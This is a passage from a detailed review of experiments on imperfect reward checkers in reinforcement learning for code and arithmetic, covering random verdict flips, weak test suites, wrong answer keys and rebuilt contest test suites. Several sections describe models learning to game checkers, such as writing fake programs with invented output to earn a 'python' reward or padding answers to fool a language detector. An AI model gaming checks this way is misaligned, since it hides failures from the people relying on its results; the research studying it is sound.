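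*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives a more general argument for tolerance. If passes and failures are flipped with the same probability p, a true reward r becomes p + (1 − 2p)r on average. This shrinks and shifts all the rewards in a group together, which does not change GRPO's advantages. With 10% of verdicts flipped on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, two runs reached 0.91 and 1.06 times the result with exact verdicts. But the argument concerns average rewards, while GRPO normalises the rewards that a group actually receives. All four arrangements in Plesner and colleagues' experiments have the same average reward, and their scores still differed.

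Learning speed is not simply proportional to the factor 1 − 2p. Adam, the optimiser in these runs, rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so a gradient 60% as large need not produce an update 60% as large. Clipping adds another term once an answer's probability has moved outside the permitted range. The flips also leave the format penalty in place, so models can still learn to deliver a code block. This could account for some of Qwen3 8B's gain at a flip rate of 50%, where the formula gives no signal about correctness. Its best scores there averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training.

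### A sweep that cannot separate the two errors

Plesner and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of false negative and false positive rates on Qwen3 8B, one run each. For every group, the software made two independent random decisions. With probability a, the false negative rate, it turned all passes into failures. With probability b, the false positive rate, it turned all failures into passes. The advantages then have three possible outcomes:

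- unchanged, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), if neither decision applies
- reversed, with probability ab, if both apply
- zero, with probability a + b − 2ab, if only one applies, because every program then gets the same reward

Exchanging a and b changes none of these probabilities. A 5% false negative rate with a 50% false positive rate leaves 47.5% of groups intact, reverses 2.5% and erases 50%, and swapping the two rates gives the same result. The design therefore cannot show which error does more harm, as the revised paper acknowledges. With rates of 5% and 50%, the best score was 0.878 with more false positives and 0.896 with more false negatives. With rates of 15% and 50%, the order reversed, with best scores of 0.886 with more false positives and 0.860 with more false negatives. These gaps of about two points between settings with essentially the same training signal give an idea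 of how much single runs vary.

Rad and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing a separate verdict for each rollout. Their comparison at a J of 0.3 does distinguish the two errors, but only for a model that starts with low accuracy.

### The claim that 15% noise is safe

These experiments do not establish that RLVR can safely tolerate 15% noise. Gupta and Joshi classify group-level flips of up to 15% as graceful because the average best score stayed within two points of the clean average. At 15%, however, the interval for the late score includes a loss of 2.7 points. That interval covers only the variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, so a new set of problems would add uncertainty. A significance test on the best scores found no clear difference from clean training (p = 0.31), but with only four runs per condition, it could easily miss a small one.

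The figure also applies only to errors that flip the rewards of a whole group of rollouts together. Gupta and Joshi note that flipping the rewards of single rollouts at a 10% rate already lowers performance by more than three points. Ordinary test suites don't behave like a whole-group flip, which accepts every wrong program and rejects every correct one on one visit to a problem and may grade perfectly on the next. Plesner and colleagues state that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

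They also tried a checker whose errors were not random. A language model read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test, and these predictions replaced the real results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each judge had only one run, and the team measured each judge's precision on the outputs of the model trained with it. Since precision also falls when fewer programs are correct, it is hard to tell whether the lower precision caused the worse training result or followed from it.

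### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues chose a task with an exact checker so that they could measure this kind of failure. Their models added and subtracted three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Software can generate unlimited such problems, so every training step used new ones. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

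Some runs flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Others gave the checker a fixed rule that produced errors, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions. Before training, the two models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of these.

| Injected error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
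| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues classify the random errors as ones that delay learning. This fits the results for Qwen, which lost at most 3.4 points. But OLMo ended 13.5 points below its score with clean training when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers, so for OLMo the delay caused a large loss within 500 steps.

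False negatives tied to the formula marker did little harm, because the models could stop using it. An extreme version rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, although later than usual.

Systematic false positives were much more damaging. When near misses counted as correct, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every rollout then received the same reward, and accuracy stalled. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the models opened with that word and mostly continued with sound arithmetic, and accuracy again plateaued. With "python", they wrote something resembling a program and invented its output. For the sum above, one response gave −33.0534 instead of 79.637. The reward reinforced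 a way of answering that nearly always failed, and accuracy collapsed.

To explain the difference, the team defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They computed advantages from the exact checker's verdicts and averaged them over the outputs that contained the trigger. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

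| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompany good answers spread through the model's outputs and caused plateaus, whether they were common or fairly rare at the start. For phrases that accompany bad answers, the effect depended on how common they were. "Let me verify" disappeared from the outputs, and accuracy stayed close to normal. "Reason step by", which was about twice as common, spread until the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. In the theoretical case where a correct program competes with an accepted bug, the outcome also depended on how common the bug was at the start.

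Youden's J at the start of training could not have distinguished these cases. None of the four checkers rejected correct answers, and each phrase appeared in at most 12.8% of outputs, so J began above 0.8 every time. It fell wherever the model learned the phrase, approaching zero as nearly every output came to contain the phrase and the checker accepted nearly everything. A higher starting J can even accompany a worse result. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the initial FPR was lower than when it accepted them on both sides, but final accuracy was also lower, especially for OLMo. A one-sided rule probably pushes the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

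The effect also depended on how reliably "python" earned its undeserved reward. When it did so only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. The version in which the word always earned the reward is the closest match to the persistent errors of test suites.

The main outcomes recurred across three seeds and with the larger OLMo3-32B, but only partly with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions. The "python" trigger had no effect on this model because it never wrote the word during training. Most of the rules that accepted near misses made it collapse instead of plateau. The harm from a checker's flaw therefore depends on what the model already tends to write.

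Using the exact checker on one training step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Wrong answer keys in mathematics

A related dispute concerns math problems, where the checker compares an answer with a key. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. Shao, Li and colleagues reported large gains in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) from answer keys that were supposedly all wrong.

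Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those supposedly wrong keys and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because the answers were correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It finished 8.5 to 10 points below a model trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. As the share of wrong keys rose from 10% to 100%, the shortfall grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points, and they found no threshold below which wrong keys were harmless.

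These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A loss of 1.5 points at a 10% error rate is well inside Plesner and colleagues' interval for that rate, although the tasks and scores differ. The kinds of error also differ. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were answers that the base model had produced, so the model could easily repeat them. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. Each wrong key always rejects the correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, which makes J negative on that problem. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are a poor model of the deterministic checkers in common use.

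They also tested naturally occurring errors. In a sample of 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, they found and corrected 372 faulty ones. Five models trained on the original sample scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected version.

### From injected errors to real test suites

Resampled flips are among the mildest errors a checker can make, and rewarding a certain word on every problem is among the most severe. The persistent, task-specific errors that Zhang describes in real test suites fall between the two.

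A model could learn a particular wrong program that exploits a gap in one test suite, but that takes repeated training on the same problem. Plesner and colleagues trained their models on each MBPP problem about 33 times, with 16 rollouts each time. Rad and colleagues trained theirs on each problem only twice, with eight rollouts each time, which leaves much less opportunity to learn a persistent bug. A model could learn a type of bug faster if many suites fail to catch it. If few suites test empty inputs, for example, a model could learn to stop handling them, and this omission would then act much like a trigger word.

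Injected errors can show that rewarding a habitual mistake would be dangerous, but they cannot show how often real test suites reward one. That depends on how many of the wrong programs a model tends to write would pass the tests. Zhu and Kang's answer keys come closest to a realistic false positive, since each one repeatedly rewards a mistake the model already makes on one problem. But they also reject every correct answer, which a suite with too few tests does not. Deleting selected tests from a thorough suite would imitate a weak suite more closely, because correct programs would still pass, but so would programs with particular bugs.

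## Experiments that swap test suites in competitive programming

In competitive programming, researchers can change the tests while keeping the same problems. Contest websites publish problem statements and many contestants' programs, often with the official verdict, but keep most of their tests private. Anyone who trains a model on these problems therefore has to supply other tests, and several teams have written different ones for much the same problems. Two older collections, CodeContests and TACO, serve as baselines. CodeContests made most of its tests by randomly altering existing inputs, while TACO had a language model write inputs directly.

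Four studies compare training on an older test suite with training on a newer one. *HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) and *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compare their tests with TACO's. *CodeContests+* and *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) build on CodeContests. The table shows the share of problems solved in a single attempt on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The teams used different parts of the benchmark, so only scores within a row are comparable.

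| New tests | Old tests | Model and algorithm | Problems in the two runs | Old tests' score | New tests' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests | TACO | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | the same, about 5,000 | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Themis | TACO | four 7B Qwen2.5 models, GRPO | overlapping | 18.5% (mean) | 19.5% (mean) |
| CodeContests+ | CodeContests | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | described inconsistently | 78.6% (medium problems) | 81.2% (medium problems) |
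| CodeContests-O | CodeContests | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | overlapping | 27.1% | 34.6% |

Training with the newer tests gives the higher score in every row. However, the papers do not report how much these scores vary across random seeds, and each team evaluated tests it had built.

### How the newer suites are built

Randomly altering an input often violates the problem's constraints. If a problem asks for an ordering of a graph without cycles, changing one edge can create a cycle, and then no correct answer exists. *CodeContests+* reports that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests satisfied the problems' stated constraints. Language models can also write inputs directly, but only short ones, because they cannot write out something as large as a graph with a million vertices.

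Short test inputs let through programs that produce correct output but are too slow for the contest's time limit. These programs are false positives because contests count late answers as wrong, and Ye et al. call them slow positives. According to an estimate cited by He et al., 46% of the programs that pass CodeContests' tests are slow positives.

Large inputs do not always expose a slow program. He et al. give the example of an algorithm whose running time on a tree grows with the number of nodes multiplied by the tree's depth. Random trees are shallow, so the program is fast even on big ones. It fails only on a tree shaped like a long chain, where the depth equals the number of nodes. Tests can run every line of the program without revealing that it is slow.

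Newer methods have a language model write programs that generate test inputs. He et al. used GPT-4o to produce three kinds of input for each problem. For the first, the model wrote ten small inputs directly. For the second, it wrote a function that generates random valid inputs. For the third, which they call hacking inputs, it listed plausible but flawed solutions and, for each one, wrote a generator of inputs meant to make it fail. They took the expected outputs from contestants' correct programs and kept only those on which two programs agreed.

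In CodeContests+, a second model-written program, the validator, rejects inputs that break the constraints and reports why, so that the model can fix its generator. A third program, the checker, handles problems with several right answers, where comparing output with one stored answer would reject correct programs. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two known correct programs instead of a validator, and keeps an input only if both finish within the limits and give the same output. Its dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

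Cai and colleagues use contestants' submissions to improve the tests. GPT-5 writes a test generator, and the software runs the resulting tests on programs known to be correct or incorrect, then reports back to GPT-5 which correct ones failed and which incorrect ones passed. This repeats until the tests accept 95% of the correct programs and reject 90% of the incorrect ones, for at most three rounds. The final suites average 40 tests per problem, less than half as many as CodeContests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, by contrast, uses about 200 tests per problem, chosen for variety.

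Some wrong verdicts come from the checker or the sandbox rather than the tests. Fu and colleagues took 700 problems that needed a checker. Their first attempt produced a valid one for 334 problems, and a round of review raised the number to 426. They also ran the public tests for 8,234 problems in two sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted code). They counted 7,058 passes in their own sandbox and 6,851 in Firejail, a common choice that He and colleagues used for training. Fu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with DAPO was more stable on their data and improved results mainly on medium and hard problems.

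### Error rates depend on who measures them

He et al. compared their tests with TACO's on programs whose official verdicts they could obtain, using ten programs per problem from each source. The table shows results for some of these sources, averaged over difficulty levels.

| Programs judged | TACO precision | HardTests precision | TACO recall | HardTests recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, AtCoder problems | 70.0% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 94.8% |
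| GPT-4o, AtCoder problems | 88.6% | 94.9% | 71.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Codeforces problems | 50.4% | 69.8% | 79.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, Codeforces problems | 86.9% | 92.0% | 78.7% | 94.9% |
| Human contestants, Codeforces problems | 81.5% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 93.0% |

The recall figures in the last row are recalculated from the paper's results for each difficulty level. The paper gives 64.6% and 74.4%, which come from dividing the sum of the recall figures for four levels by five instead of four.

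He and colleagues report that HardTests raised precision by an average of 11.3 points and recall by 17.5 points. Precision improved most when a weak model attempted hard problems. On the hardest Codeforces problems, only 9.8% of the Qwen programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 50.0% of those that passed HardTests. On human submissions, HardTests had slightly lower precision than TACO. He and colleagues attribute this difference between models and humans to slow programs, which make up 30.0% of the models' wrong programs and 14.9% of the contestants'. The results for models matter more for reinforcement learning because models write the training rollouts.

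Most of the extra precision comes from ordinary random inputs. With only the directly written inputs, precision on the Qwen programs for AtCoder was 55.5%. Adding the random inputs raised it to 81.9%, and adding the hacking inputs raised it to 85.6%. The comparison is also slightly unfair to TACO, because the team removed official tests that TACO includes for some problems.

When Cai and colleagues measured HardTests on their own pool of about 11 million submissions, it accepted only 68.1% of correct programs, compared with the 93.0% that He and colleagues had found on human submissions. Time limits may account for part of the gap. In one case that He and colleagues describe, a correct program was rejected because it ran out of time on their large inputs. They suggest using processors that match the contest site's.

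The figures that Cai and colleagues report for their own test suites are probably too high. They report a TPR of 89.37% and a TNR of 90.89%, but they measured both on the same submissions that they had used to revise the suites. In the version published in July 2026, they report 89.35% and 90.30%, which match the earlier version's results after two rounds of revision instead of three.

Ye and colleagues measured how many wrong programs their tests reject but not the TPR, so it is unclear whether the new tests also reject more correct programs. Their best suites, reduced to about 20 tests per problem, caught 94.7% of the wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests. The wrong programs came from the same method as the examples used to choose which tests to keep, so the 94.7% may also be too high.

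### Reinforcement learning with old and new tests

He and colleagues ran the training experiment that most clearly holds the problems fixed. They chose about 5,000 problems that appear in both HardTests and TACO and trained Qwen3-4B on them twice with GRPO and the all-tests-pass reward, changing only the tests. For each run, they took the checkpoint with the best validation reward in the first 100 steps and evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, with programs written in C++.

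| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within five | Solved within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 52.0% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 51.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 57.9% | 64.8% |

The difference in one-attempt accuracy is 2.5 points, or less than three problems out of 105. With ten attempts the difference is larger, at 68 problems solved against 60. He and colleagues also show a validation curve that is generally higher for HardTests. This is evidence of faster learning only if the same tests graded both runs, because TACO's low recall would give an identical model a lower reward.

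It is unclear why TACO's tests would make the model worse. A later version of the paper lists a batch size of 32, with 32 rollouts for each problem and no KL penalty. If the batch size counts problems and the original runs used the same settings, 100 steps covered about 3,200 problems without needing to repeat any, so the model could not have learned a bug by practicing one problem repeatedly. It could have learned a habit that many of TACO's suites tolerate, such as writing slow programs, or received a weak signal because the tests rejected so many correct answers. HardTests is better in both respects, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. A loss of 1.5 points in a single run could also be chance.

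Ye and colleagues trained four related models, which gives some replication. They used GRPO with 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem, again without a KL penalty. Their learning curves run to 1,000 steps, or about six passes through the roughly 10,000 problems.

| Model | Before training | TACO tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9% | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.6% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
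| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 15.9% | 18.7% | 20.1% |

All four LiveCodeBench comparisons show higher scores with the new tests, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. If the two suites were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 16. The same models also did better on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, by averages of 1.4 and 1.7 points. The "3-5 percent" improvement in the abstract is relative to the untrained models, so it includes the benefit of reinforcement learning with any reasonable tests. The paper reports an average of 56.7 for Qwen2.5-7B with Themis tests, but averaging the same columns as in the other rows gives 53.9. With the corrected figure, the new tests add about 1.3 points on average over TACO's.

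Even this small gain may not come entirely from the tests. Ye and colleagues say that data cleaning and failed test generation removed some problems. The counts in their histograms add up to about 12,300 problems before rebuilding and 10,300 after, a loss of about one in six. A problem for which a strong model cannot write valid tests may also be confusing to train on, so removing it could help whichever tests are used.

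The old test suites varied in size. About 40% of the TACO problems had five tests or fewer, while every rebuilt problem had at least 16 before reduction. The average effect may be small because most problems already had a moderately large suite.

A second experiment by the same team used KodCode, a synthetic dataset with weaker tests. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which solved 15.9% of LiveCodeBench problems before training. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen KodCode problems raised this only to 16.4%. The reward quickly approached 1, which left most groups with almost no training signal. The team attributes this to false positives, but easy problems would have the same effect. Removing problems that were easy or had few tests raised the score to 17.5%, and rebuilding the tests for the remaining problems raised it to 19.4%. This last gain is the most direct evidence on the effect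 of test quality, provided that the rebuilding kept nearly all of those problems.

HardTests' 2.5-point advantage and each individual gain in the Themis table would be hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds that Zhang and colleagues found. Their models worked on whole code repositories, so the figures may not carry over exactly to competitive programming.

### Using tests to select training examples

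Tests can also filter data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. He and colleagues tried two forms of this in 2025. One was distillation from a teacher, in which the answers come from a stronger model. The team collected one answer per problem from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the results. Qwen's score on the 105 benchmark problems rose from 17.0% to 32.9% with all 46,600 answers, but only to 25.2% with the 13,000 that HardTests accepted.

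They conclude that test quality matters less in this setting, but they compared a small filtered set with an unfiltered one more than three times as large. The comparison shows that discarding 72% of the data hurt performance more than the filtering helped. The filter also changed the mix of problems, because it kept only those that DeepSeek-R1 had solved and the team had generated tests for. To isolate test quality, they would have needed a second set of 13,000 answers, chosen at random or with TACO's tests.

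Self-distillation trains a model on its own answers. He et al. sampled five answers per problem from Qwen3-4B and selected 4,989 problems where at least one answer passed HardTests and at least one failed. They then fine-tuned the model on one answer per problem.

| Answers used | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Failing answers | 34.0% | 54.9% |
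| Randomly chosen answers | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passing answers | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Here all three models were fine-tuned on the same problems and the same number of examples, and the one trained on passing answers did best. But fine-tuning lowered one-attempt accuracy in all three, and the model trained on random answers did worse than the one trained on failing answers, which is hard to explain except as noise or a side effect of fine-tuning. The experiment supports using a verdict to choose training examples, but it provides no evidence that HardTests' verdicts are more useful than TACO's, because the team did not filter a training set with TACO.

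The 2026 conference version, *HARDTESTGEN*, reports 26,600 problems with generated tests. The 2025 version had 47,136 problems, 32,500 of them with tests. The gain in precision is similar, at 11.22 points. According to the 2026 abstract, better tests helped in reinforcement learning and in rejection sampling, which means fine-tuning on sampled answers that pass the tests. The abstract contains no claim about distillation from a teacher.

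### Do fewer false negatives explain the gain from CodeContests+?

*CodeContests+* tested the old and new test suites on 1.72 million labelled submissions to 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the old tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs and rejected at least nine tenths of the wrong ones. The causes included invalid inputs and a lack of checkers for problems with several right answers. The published abstract accordingly describes the improvement as mainly a higher true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct programs accepted.

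For the training comparison, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning examples, then trained it with DAPO, using a reward of +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. They averaged 15 answers per benchmark problem, which reduces the noise in evaluating a model but not the variation between training runs. Scores rose from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. The team doesn't give the number of training steps in its description of the experiment.

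The paper describes the training problems in two ways. In one passage, both runs used an identical set. In another, the team compared the original CodeContests with a high-quality subset of problems on which the new tests have a TPR and TNR of at least 0.9. If the old run used all of CodeContests, the gain partly reflects better problem selection. If both runs used the subset, the problems were the same, but the team chose them because the new tests work well on them. The full new dataset has almost twice as many problems that meet this standard as the old one, so at most a little over half of the subset would meet it under the old tests. Both setups favour the new tests, so a gain of one to three points is modest.

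DAPO may explain why the gain was not larger. It replaces groups in which every rollout fails, so a problem whose suite rejects every program drops out of training. Repairing that suite has much the same effect as adding a problem to the dataset. A faulty suite probably does more damage when it accepts a few programs, since these may be wrong or may match an arbitrary choice in the reference answer.

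This makes fewer false negatives a plausible explanation, but a later measurement by Cai and colleagues complicates it. They found nearly the same TPR for both suites, 85.2% for CodeContests and between 83.8% and 85.7% for three sizes of CodeContests+. The TNR rose from 81.5% to between 86.0% and 89.4%. These results suggest that CodeContests+ reduced false positives but barely changed false negatives.

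The two accounts differ by more than sampling error could explain. If 4,000 of 10,166 problems have a TPR of at most 0.1, the average across all problems cannot exceed about 65%. Cai and colleagues excluded correct submissions that failed the public example tests, which would remove some apparent false negatives. They also show that adding checkers raises every dataset's TPR, so their figure for CodeContests may include checkers that the original lacks. The results of He and colleagues are closer to those of Cai and colleagues, with CodeContests' generated tests accepting 84% to 93% of correct model-written programs for Codeforces problems.

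The explanation for the training result depends on how the old run graded its programs. If it used CodeContests as released, without checkers, it rejected many correct programs, and fixing that probably helped. But the new tests also accept fewer wrong programs, and no run in the experiment changes only one of these error rates. A run that added checkers to the old tests and dropped the invalid inputs would have come closer to isolating the effect of rejecting fewer correct programs.

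### The largest reported gain

*CodeContests-O* compares training datasets through reinforcement learning, although its abstract calls the training "fine-tuning." Cai and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to Codeforces problems. From that common starting point, they ran GRPO separately with each dataset, using a batch size of 16 and four rollouts per problem. Training with the paper's new dataset raised the LiveCodeBench score by 9.52 points over the starting model, 7.47 points more than training with CodeContests did.

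| Tests used in GRPO | TPR | TNR | All problems | Medium problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 25.1% | 13.3% |
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 27.1% | 13.6% |
| CodeContests+, 25 tests per problem | 85.7% | 86.0% | 26.5% | 12.2% |
| CodeContests+, 62 tests per problem | 85.1% | 88.8% | 29.2% | 16.4% |
| CodeContests+, 97 tests per problem | 83.8% | 89.4% | 29.6% | 19.9% |
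| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% | 26.5% | 14.1% |
| CodeContests-O | 89.4% | 90.9% | 34.6% | 26.6% |

The HardTests row uses a different collection of problems, so comparing it with the other rows does not isolate the effect of the test suite. CodeContests has 13,610 problems and CodeContests-O has 11,682, after filtering. Only the three CodeContests+ rows share exactly the same problems, and the one difference between them is how many times the team ran each generator.

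Of the comparisons in these studies, those three rows come closest to testing the effect of false positives. Between the smallest and largest versions, the TNR rose by 3.3 points, the TPR fell by 1.8, and the benchmark score rose by 3.1. Catching more wrong programs seems to have helped, even though the tests also rejected more correct ones. That agrees with the theoretical prediction that false positives do more harm while a model still fails most problems. However, the smallest version of CodeContests+ produced a lower score than CodeContests, despite a better TPR and TNR. Either the 1,900 additional problems in CodeContests made up for its weaker tests, or differences of this size are within the noise.

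The difference in results between the largest CodeContests+ suite and CodeContests-O is harder to explain. The gain over the starting model more than doubles, from 4.6 to 9.5 points, although the two datasets contain almost the same number of problems and CodeContests-O improves TPR by 5.5 points and TNR by 1.5. For a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, Rad and colleagues' equation gives correct programs an average advantage over wrong ones of 1.61 with the CodeContests+ suite and 1.77 with CodeContests-O, a difference of only 9%.

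Average error rates therefore do not explain the result, at least if errors are random. The errors may be distributed differently across problems, so that CodeContests-O repairs suites that had provided no useful signal. The rates may also be misleading because they were measured on contestants' programs, while GRPO needs correct verdicts on programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Measurements by He and colleagues show that a suite's precision can differ greatly between those two groups of programs.

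The starting model may also have made large gains easier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the public instruction-tuned version of the model, scores 29.3% without any of this training, more than four of the six GRPO-trained models in the table. The initial fine-tuning seems to have left the model below what it could do, so some of the later improvement may be recovery that, by chance, went further in one run than in the others. Repeating the CodeContests+ and CodeContests-O runs with several seeds would show how much of the five-point gap between them is luck.

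## A preregistered comparison of short and extended test suites

Most of the contest-programming studies trained one model once per suite, often on problem sets that only partly overlapped. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) reports a smaller but better-controlled experiment. It compares two sets of runs, each with five seeds, that differ only in the suite that supplies the reward. The experiment addresses how training on suites that accept wrong programs affects a model, a question Rajan (2026) left open in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* after measuring how often suites accept such programs.

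The study is also preregistered: before the main runs, Zhang wrote down the central question, the number of runs and the result that would count as harmless. This prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis with the most striking answer after seeing the data. Zhang labels later analyses as exploratory, and these include several of the most interesting results.

### Three tests or about a hundred

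*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of 974 short Python exercises. For each one, a crowdworker wrote a problem statement, a solution and three tests.

Three tests leave obvious gaps. For example, one exercise is to remove the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string, but no test string contains the character more than twice, so a program that deletes every occurrence passes. Every solution that Austin and colleagues sampled from their best model did this. To estimate how common such gaps are, they wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model passed the original tests on 33 of these problems but the harder tests on only 29, so about 12% of its apparently correct solutions were wrong.

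MBPP+ is an extended version of MBPP from EvalPlus, a testing project that Liu and colleagues started with HumanEval. It starts from a subset of about 427 problems that MBPP's creators had checked by hand. A language model generates new test inputs, software alters existing inputs to make more, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The first release had 399 problems, which the project later cut to 378, mainly by removing problems whose original tests were wrong.

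If a test suite takes its expected outputs from a reference solution that contains a bug, it accepts only the buggy output and rejects correct programs. EvalPlus revised the reference solutions for three problems in June 2024, and Zhang found further faults.

### The experiment

The main model is Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already trained for programming. Zhang trained it with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 problems, with eight rollouts per group. Programs earned reward by passing MBPP's original tests in five runs, and by passing the additional MBPP+ tests instead in the other five. Zhang then repeated the design with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

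Held-out scores come from 128 other MBPP problems and the 164 problems of HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval. Each trained model wrote eight programs per problem, and the extended suites graded all of them.

Zhang preregistered a test of whether training on the short suite lowers held-out accuracy. It was a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1.5 points, set before any pilot run. The short suite passes if the upper end of the plausible range for the loss in accuracy is below that margin. Zhang also required that wrong programs not receive a growing share of the rewards during training.

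### A small difference in held-out accuracy

After 400 steps, the MBPP+ runs of the main model scored 0.20 points higher than the MBPP runs. The 95% upper confidence bound on the difference is 0.75 points, half the margin. Zhang calculated the bound in six ways and got results from 0.70 to 1.07 points. The second condition also held, so the short suite passed.

The result rules out a large loss in held-out accuracy for this model and training length, but it does not show that the suites are equally good. Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as "held-out accuracy unaffected", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. Zhang notes that five seeds cannot reliably detect true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

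Such gaps would matter here because training raised scores by only about two points overall, with gains of 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. A loss just under the 1.5-point margin would have cancelled about three quarters of the overall gain, and a loss of 0.75 points would have cancelled more than a third.

Theory predicts a gap too small for this experiment to detect. If MBPP+ verdicts are taken as correct, the original tests accepted about 99% of correct programs and 18% of wrong ones during training, which gives a J of about 0.81. By Rad and colleagues' equation, correct programs then have about 82% of the advantage over wrong ones that they would have under an accurate suite. An 18% loss on a two-point gain is about 0.4 points, well within Zhang's interval. The result is therefore compatible both with no harm and with the slowdown that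 random errors at these rates would cause.

The overall score also combines two benchmarks with different results. Zhang's breakdown implies that the MBPP+ runs were about 0.6 points ahead on the held-out MBPP problems and very slightly behind on HumanEval+. HumanEval+ contributes more than half of the problems, so it lowered the overall score.

The grader may have favoured the extended suite. The MBPP+ runs trained on the same kind of tests that graded them, although on different problems, so they might have gained from learning the suite's conventions. This possible bias makes the extended suite's small lead less convincing. Zhang also graded programs on only the additional tests, while the official EvalPlus score requires them to pass the original tests too. Regrading the DeepSeek and Llama programs by the official rule changed the gaps by at most about 0.1 points. Zhang had not kept the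 Qwen programs and could not regrade them.

For Llama, the interval on the held-out MBPP problems alone extends beyond a 1.5-point loss under either rule. The interval is wide, so this is not evidence of harm, but the results do not rule out a loss of that size.

### What the extra reward paid for

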